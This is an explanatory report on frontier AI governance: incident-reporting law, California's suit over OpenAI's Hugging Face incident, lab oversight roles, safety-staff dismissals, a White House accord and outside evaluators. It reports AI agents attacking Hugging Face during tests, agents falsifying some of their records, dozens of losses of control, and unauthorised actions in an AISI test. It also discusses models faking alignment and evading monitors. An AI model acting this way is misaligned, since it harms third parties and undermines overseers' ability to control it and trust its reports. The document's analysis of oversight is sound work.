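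It is less clear whether the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. KQED describes SB 53 as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to report it. But the law's fourth category, which covers deception of the developer, excludes only tests designed to bring out that deception. ExploitGym measures hacking, and METR found that agents had falsified some of their records, so California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI outside such a test. It would still have to show that their behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

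The EU Code looks more straightforward, because its five-day category covers serious cyberattacks. If the incident fell into that category, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by 25 July, five days after it connected its models to the attack. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but this does not establish whether it filed a formal report anywhere.

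### California's lawsuit

On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments properly and misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta argues that this breached California's Unfair Competition Law and made the company a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. He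 also says the company obstructed his investigation by refusing to give details of everything it knew (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company cites its technical report, the independent investigation, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure policy, and says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

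OpenAI's technical report supports part of the first accusation. Staff had seen warning signs, and on 27 June they let a test continue after an alert. But "ignored" is too strong for early July, when responders shut down a service and repaired it. The numbers are harder to interpret. If they are right, the public has heard of about a third of the incidents. The rest might be minor, or might include some that OpenAI had good reason to disclose. Nobody outside the company can tell without a description of each one.

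OpenAI is partly right that it is being singled out, since other developers have had similar failures. But no other company has disclosed an attack by its own models on this scale, and a danger being common in an industry does little to excuse a company that saw specific signs of it.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the order to change its practices would probably matter most.

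The case may also affect how much companies choose to reveal, because OpenAI's detailed report gives its critics dates and decisions they could not otherwise have known. During its own work, METR similarly worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again. The risk of discouraging openness is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory for serious incidents, since a company that must report has less to gain from silence, but it is a weak excuse for misleading statements, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of making.

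### Incidents at other companies

According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed by August that their models had reached real organisations during tests. Neither has described an attack comparable to the one on Hugging Face.

In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. It noted that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers did not mean they had had no failures. Meta's disclosure soon afterwards supports this point.

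Developers can also warn each other privately. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company finds a new way to get past a model's safeguards, for example, it can tell the others before attackers try it on their models.

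This is useful because competitors often have similar weaknesses, and a company might tell a small group of specialists something it could not safely publish. But information shared under the agreement does not reach the public, developers outside the Forum, or a company like Hugging Face, which might become the next target. Since the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether members share serious incidents promptly or mostly exchange information they lose little by revealing.

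### What confidential reports leave unknown

Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. Until the first one appears, the public has no official count of the critical safety incidents developers have reported, and does not know whether OpenAI filed a report about Hugging Face.

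Outsiders cannot compare companies by the number of incidents they disclose. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, detects nine and publishes all nine, while another has 20, detects four and publishes two. The first appears to have more than four times as many incidents as the second, although it had half as many. A combined summary of several companies' incidents cannot correct for this, because it doesn't identify the companies or show how closely each one monitors its models.

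The public also cannot tell whether incidents are becoming more common, which safeguards fail most often, or how many serious accidents staff narrowly prevented. Reports of near misses could help answer the last two questions, but most near misses fall outside the legal definitions, so developers usually don't have to disclose them.

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed report could teach attackers how to exploit an unfixed weakness, and staff may describe mistakes more openly if their accounts will not appear in the news. But a regulator could withhold the technical method and still publish the date, the type of failure, how long it lasted and who detected it. In the Hugging Face case, those details would have shown that staff received an alert two weeks before the attack and did not stop the test.

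Investigators need a fuller record than the public does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep information about an agent's actions, tools and reasoning, and make it available on request. Without such a rule, a developer can decide that an event is not reportable and then delete the evidence others would need to challenge that decision.

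## Who decides inside the company, and who can object

Someone inside the company decides whether an incident is reportable, whether the safeguards are good enough and whether training should stop. Large companies usually divide such decisions among four roles. A risk owner manages a particular risk day to day. An advisory body examines the evidence and recommends what to do, and an executive decides. The board of directors oversees the executive and can sometimes reverse the decision.

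Companies divide the work because people judge risk differently depending on what they stand to lose. An executive who has promised customers a new model in October has more reason to find the evidence reassuring than an adviser with no launch to protect. But separate roles help only if the people in them pass warnings to one another, which did not happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

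### Who holds each role

The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) come from a Future of Life Institute comparison of the safety frameworks that companies had published by September 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. All three companies may have changed their arrangements since. The OpenAI entries come mainly from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, and the Anthropic entries come mainly from its current Responsible Scaling Policy. A dash means the institute's comparison identifies nobody in the role.

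| | Owns the risk | Advises | Decides | Oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff experts, who draft and criticise the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | Preparedness team, which compiles the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | "OpenAI Leadership" | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
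| Google DeepMind | – | AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviews how staff apply the framework | One or more internal councils, which may include the AGI Safety Council | The same councils |
| Meta | – | Research and product teams, plus a multidisciplinary review group when needed | A leadership team with unnamed members | – |
| xAI | Designated risk owners | – | – | – |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a risk report, so either should be able to block it. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two and does not state who appoints or dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses, the officer's veto depends on their willingness to lose the job.

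The officer's other duties under Anthropic's policy include approving development and deployment decisions, interpreting the policy, reviewing major contracts and making sure the safety work has enough resources. Staff can also report breaches of the policy to the officer. The officer therefore sees most of what is going on, but may have to judge a complaint about a release he or she approved.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership may approve or reject, so it can't block a release itself. It also approves the threat models, which gives it influence over what staff test for. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions and "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action", according to wording quoted by the Future of Life Institute. On paper this is a stronger power than Anthropic's policy gives its board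 in ordinary cases, although any board can normally overrule management. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs would let each of several senior leaders veto a run.

The committee's power to reverse a decision is most useful before a release. Afterwards, the committee can order staff to take a model offline, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model. It therefore needs to know about a contested decision while there is still time to change it, and a general oversight role does not guarantee that it will.

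When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan that "appropriate" corporate bodies must approve. The framework names three councils as examples: the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An outsider cannot tell from this which council has to agree, or whether one council's refusal would be enough to stop a release.

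The gaps are wider at Meta and xAI. Meta's leadership team can approve a release, ask for more testing or halt it, but the framework doesn't say who is on the team. xAI's framework doesn't explicitly say how the company reaches a decision. It does say that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark has identified, and the Future of Life Institute infers from this that a bad result may not automatically lead to a pause. Both companies presumably have people who make these decisions, but unless a company names them, outsiders can't later check whether the right person made the decision.

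### One decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. The company's policy always requires a risk report to cover any model it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with the models. In this example, they approve the report on 1 February.

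The executives must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Including the feedback is a good rule because it lets directors and trustees see what employees objected to. But they see it after the decision has been made, and the current policy does not require the company to wait for either body to respond. Under the 2025 version, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, such decisions went to the board and the trust before the company moved forward.

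Anthropic does need the approval of the board and the trust if marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Suppose Anthropic judged that models like its new one posed a high risk to the world, but wanted to continue because rivals were about to have something similar. The executives' approval on 1 February would not be enough, because both bodies would also have to agree explicitly.

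The policy does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether the argument plays a major role. The people who write and approve the report will probably decide, and they can avoid the extra vote by arguing that the absolute risk is low. They may sincerely believe this, but the rule gives executives a reason to prefer that argument in close cases, when a second opinion would be most useful.

An external review becomes compulsory if the new model has crossed the threshold for AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can find that too much is missing. Anthropic would have to send the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, here by 8 February, and would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days, by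 10 March, but the model could have been doing research inside the company during all of this time.

### The trust and the founders' votes

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to give some power over Anthropic to people who do not profit from its shares. Its trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public.

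The trust has modest powers over individual safety decisions. An April 2026 revision of the policy entitled it to regular briefings and let it request an external review of any risk report. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for executives to pick friendly ones. When Anthropic changes the policy, the board approves the change and only has to consult the trust. The trust has no right to delay a release, except where marginal risk plays a major role.

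The trustees' power to choose directors is much greater but hard to use quickly. A board could remove a chief executive who ignored a serious danger, and trustees who found the board too passive could elect different directors. That might take months, while a decision to release a model can take days. The threat may still influence executives even if no one carries it out. However, trustees would probably hesitate to replace directors over one disputed release, so this power is strong in a crisis, but they can do little more than advise in an ordinary disagreement.

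The founders hold most of the remaining power. Fortune reports that a holding company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not weaken this control. The arrangement ends if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

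Under this arrangement, buying shares would not let an investment fund force Anthropic to release models sooner or spend less on safety. The founders' pledges may also reduce their personal interest in a high share price. But the arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who think they are taking too much risk. One of those founders, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive and approves the risk reports.

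The trust is therefore the main body that could restrain the founders, and its independence depends partly on how hard its powers are to change. Those powers have no end date, but Fortune notes that the company can amend them. The founders could pass an amendment alone if it needed only an ordinary majority of shareholders, so the trust would be far more secure if amendments also needed the trustees' consent or a much larger majority. The trust is a weak check on any one release, but it seems a real check on management in a serious dispute, provided that the trustees are willing to use their powers and the founders leave the trust in place.

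### Three lines of defence

Banks and other companies that manage large risks often organise the work into three lines of defence. The first is the people who take the risk in their everyday work, such as the researchers who train a model. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits, watch how the researchers apply them and challenge their judgement. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else does what they claim. Internal audit reports to the board, because its staff could not easily criticise managers who controlled their pay and promotion.

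Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer handles much of the company's risk oversight but also takes part in deployment decisions, so the role combines two of these functions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a pure oversight body because it makes recommendations for someone else to decide on.

Internal audit is largely missing from the published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of internal or external audit functions in Meta's or xAI's frameworks, and Google DeepMind's mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard. OpenAI's framework calls for outside auditors to check its security controls on highly capable models. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, and roughly once a year pays a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. None of these measures creates a permanent team that can investigate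 any part of the company and report its findings to the board.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give someone, such as a head of internal audit, the job of assuring the board that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. Internal auditors support this person, as do external auditors where appropriate. The Code also requires a board committee or other independent body to oversee the work. It asks companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information, which prevents a company from satisfying the rule by appointing an auditor with no team and no access to information.

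Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not screen its contractors' chats for eleven months, a lapse of the kind an internal auditor might catch. An auditor with no knowledge of biology could have found the gap by taking a sample of conversations and checking whether the filter had screened each one. If contractors accounted for 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 would have included at least one of theirs about 95% of the time. An auditor who sampled from every group of users would have needed far fewer conversations. Anthropic's 2025 policy recommended this kind of sampling for its security controls, but these filters were a deployment safeguard.

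An audit function adds friction and needs people who understand both auditing and AI, and executives can weaken it by limiting its budget or access. Auditors are also better at establishing that a control works as described than at judging whether it is enough. For example, they could confirm that a monitor had processed every log without knowing whether it would detect a model that was hiding something. Still, the case for having auditors at frontier developers is strong, because several of the failures that companies disclosed in 2026 were ordinary ones, such as failing to switch on a safeguard or pass on a warning, and auditors in other industries routinely look for such failures.

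### How employees can object

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name, and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

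Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly, correcting any confirmed breach and recording its findings. The board receives a quarterly summary that includes unsubstantiated reports, which makes it harder for an executive to hide a complaint by declaring it unfounded. The company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public.

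A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids someone to criticise the company. Anthropic promises not to impose such clauses on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Any agreement with such a clause must leave the person free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. Otherwise, outsiders might take the silence of former employees as a sign that they had nothing to report. The promise does not release anyone from the duty to keep trade secrets, and an employee may be unable to explain a danger properly without revealing some.

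These rules have two gaps. They cover only breaches of the policy, so an employee cannot use them to report that the policy is too weak, or that executives followed it and still made a reckless decision. They also guarantee that a board member will receive a complaint about the officer, but make no such guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, who has just as much say over releases.

Staff also have to know about a decision before they can object to it. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each risk report without redactions, and the company expects them to speak up if the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text, but most of them now get a version with minimal redactions. The change is understandable in a growing company with secrets to protect, but it means fewer people can notice a misleading omission.

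OpenAI staff can report concerns under its Raising Concerns Policy. The company tracks and investigates each report and takes corrective action proportionate to its findings. Staff can also read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, subject to confidentiality limits. The Future of Life Institute found no internal reporting or anti-retaliation mechanisms in the frameworks of Google DeepMind or Meta, although either company may have them in other documents. xAI's policy lets employees report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to the relevant government agencies.

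Even when staff have a channel for reporting concerns, executives may not act on them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

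### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also METR's technical contact during its own investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' explanations.

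OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said it acted "after a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not disclose the specific violations publicly.

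The former employees each gave their own account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department had not completed her request to remove it once she no longer needed it.
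- Balesni believes that all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor, and the group's letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

They published the four-page letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, on 8 October. In it, they deny leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to The Information, a technology news site that had covered the subject in September. They argue that such abrupt dismissals discourage remaining staff from speaking up, and they urge OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its commitment to place outside safety auditors within the company. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less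 access.

These accounts could both be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To tell what happened here, an outsider would need to know what the three shared or opened, what the rules said at the time, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things. OpenAI made a serious public accusation without giving enough detail for anyone to assess it, although it has a legitimate reason to be careful about personnel matters, and safety staff do handle information that could help an attacker. The former employees have given more detail, but they are describing their own conduct.

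Korbak's account, if accurate, raises a difficult problem for outside oversight. His job was to give information to investigators, so he had to judge in every conversation how much to share. If the company can decide afterwards that he shared too much, the next person in that job will naturally share less. OpenAI could reduce this risk without giving up its secrets by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its contact may disclose and who settles doubtful cases.

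It is unclear whether the usual protections against retaliation would have helped. A rule such as Anthropic's protects people who report a breach of the safety policy, but none of the three has said, in the accounts that Forlini and ABC News describe, that OpenAI dismissed them for filing such a report. They describe disputes over contact with METR, access to an inbox and work with other companies. A company that wanted to remove a critic would rarely need to cite the criticism, since most employees who handle confidential material have been careless with it at some point. It would help more if someone independent of management, such as a board committee, reviewed any proposed dismissal of staff who work on safety or with outside investigators before it took effect.

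Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies punishing the three for being outspoken. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know what the violations were cannot tell how to avoid them, and may decide it is safest to say little to outsiders.

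The dispute also reached Congress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on 31 October that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and to maintain the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. OpenAI had announced eight days earlier that it had resumed training its most advanced models. The members could ask questions and attract attention, but their letter did not oblige the company to act.

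### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, the week the dismissals became public, President Trump and the heads of six companies agreed on what the administration calls a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

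The accord, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a start", covers the same roles as the companies' own frameworks. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems. Outsiders are to evaluate the company, and an independent committee of its board is to review reports on how well the controls work.

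The September text had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

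The last commitment is weaker because, in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. They may start before there is much to audit, because the companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but if it also helped write the standards, it would later be checking its own work.

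The accord's commitments are voluntary. Duball notes that the administration announced no way of enforcing them, though Trump called them "morally binding", and describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president opposes. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but no penalty under the accord. But a company that announced an effective audit it had not carried out could be breaking SB 53's rule against misleading statements, and that law has penalties.

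The accord probably requires more change from some signatories than from others. OpenAI already has a board committee for safety, and Anthropic has a board and a trust that receive its risk reports. The Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in xAI's 2025 framework, so SpaceX may have to create one. At every signatory, the new internal team's effect depends heavily on whether it has the power to stop work. A company could meet the December deadline with either a team that reports to the board and can halt a training run or one that reports to the head of product and can only advise. None of the dated commitments protects an employee who tells the auditor something the company wants to keep private.

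## Outside evaluators, reviewers and auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but people use the word "audit" for at least four different jobs.

| Job | What it can establish | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models |
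| Reviewing a risk argument | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk | METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
| Checking procedures | Whether the company followed its own policy | The roughly yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy |
| Certifying against a standard | Whether the company meets requirements that someone else wrote | None for catastrophic risk |

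Suppose a company's policy promises to filter questions about biological weapons and to give the board test results every quarter. A tester might find a way past the filter. Someone reviewing the risk argument might object that staff had tested the filter only against old, easy attacks. A compliance checker would confirm that the board received its results each quarter, and could find the company fully compliant even if every result was bad. A certifier could refuse a certificate if the standard required a better filter, but no widely accepted standard yet specifies how well a frontier developer must protect against catastrophe.

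Most outside work so far has been testing, and it has often been rushed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside bodies that tested one developer's models before release. None had continuous access for more than three weeks.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, agrees with METR that testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

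### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, still the newest version the company lists, has unusually detailed rules for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Reviewers must have significant experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and must know how such tests can mislead. For example, a model might fake good behaviour in training to prevent its developer from changing the model's aims.

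Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid. That rules out, for example, a team whose income and standing depend entirely on work from Anthropic and its competitors. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with an Anthropic employee. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewers and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval.

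Reviewers see almost everything in the report. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and the policy doesn't allow it to remove material just because it is sensitive. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, identify key claims they dispute, and suggest how the company could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

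That last freedom makes it much harder to hide a weak argument behind a redaction. But a month is a short time to review a document like the 186-page August report, though Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. A reviewer who has only the report still can't tell what its writers left out. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment.

A review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the AI research threshold. Anthropic probably chose to have METR review the August report, since it had not concluded that any of the models had passed that threshold. The report due by mid-February 2027 may be the first that outsiders must review, because Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold. But that statement was based on forecasts, and the rule on reviews depends on a conclusion about a particular model.

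Separately, an outside reviewer checks Anthropic's procedures about once a year. The reviewer might check that risk reports came out on time and that the board received its quarterly summary of complaints. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could not object that a report had reached the wrong conclusion. This makes the check narrow, but its questions have clearer answers than most questions about catastrophic risk.

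### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works within a developer's offices and systems, often for weeks or months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the team has six members, with company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

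Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions instead. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. It was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, but knowing about a veto can influence reviewers as they write. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR also had extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the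 missing material.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations. The table is based on the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators have announced. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of these terms at length.

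| Evaluator | Subject | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, saved versions from training, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | How a model's internal workings change in training, to help staff find and fix problems | Goodfire's own tools, used on OpenAI's models |
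| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures its own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its actions and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |

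METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors as well. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo Research plans to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The fourth claim supports the second and third, because finding no subversion in tests or internal use would mean much less if a model could plan it without leaving detectable reasoning.

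OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo Research's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for information from conversations with employees is stricter, and Apollo Research can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo Research can report the gap if it appears in the logs. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, the evaluators can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

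Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This restriction is the most troubling because the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal-only model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal prototype, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which receives its full findings, but not the public. OpenAI may also ask Transluce to redact other non-public information, though Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

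*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix findings before they are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's own tests are weak, because publishing that would put nobody in danger.

Several critics think the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts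 Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule may well deter an employee with a serious complaint from making contact.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but sees it as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

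By early December, OpenAI and Apollo Research were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended and said discussions were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Researchers at Nightingale thought the narrower access could keep Apollo Research from reaching a definitive result (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

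If Meinke is right, the evaluators could perhaps say something about the first of their four claims, but little about internal use. Chen's use of "initial" suggests that more access could follow. Either way, the two sides started work without a shared understanding of what the evaluators would see, and only OpenAI can settle the question.

### What government testers can require

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. They also try to get past safeguards. They do not depend on developers' fees, and may have information about weapons and foreign hackers that private evaluators cannot get.

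Their access, however, depends on the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. Under a voluntary agreement, an institute can ask for a model, more time or a fix, but the company can refuse and release the model anyway. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can legally demand access and fine a developer that breaks the rules.

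When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, it said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own programme of outside attacks confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. A legal right to test the final version for a minimum number of days would have let AISI check OpenAI's claims, though it would have delayed the launch.

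Voluntary testing can still have large effects. Anthropic paused some training after incidents that included unauthorised actions by one of its models in an AISI test, though AISI could not have ordered the pause.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

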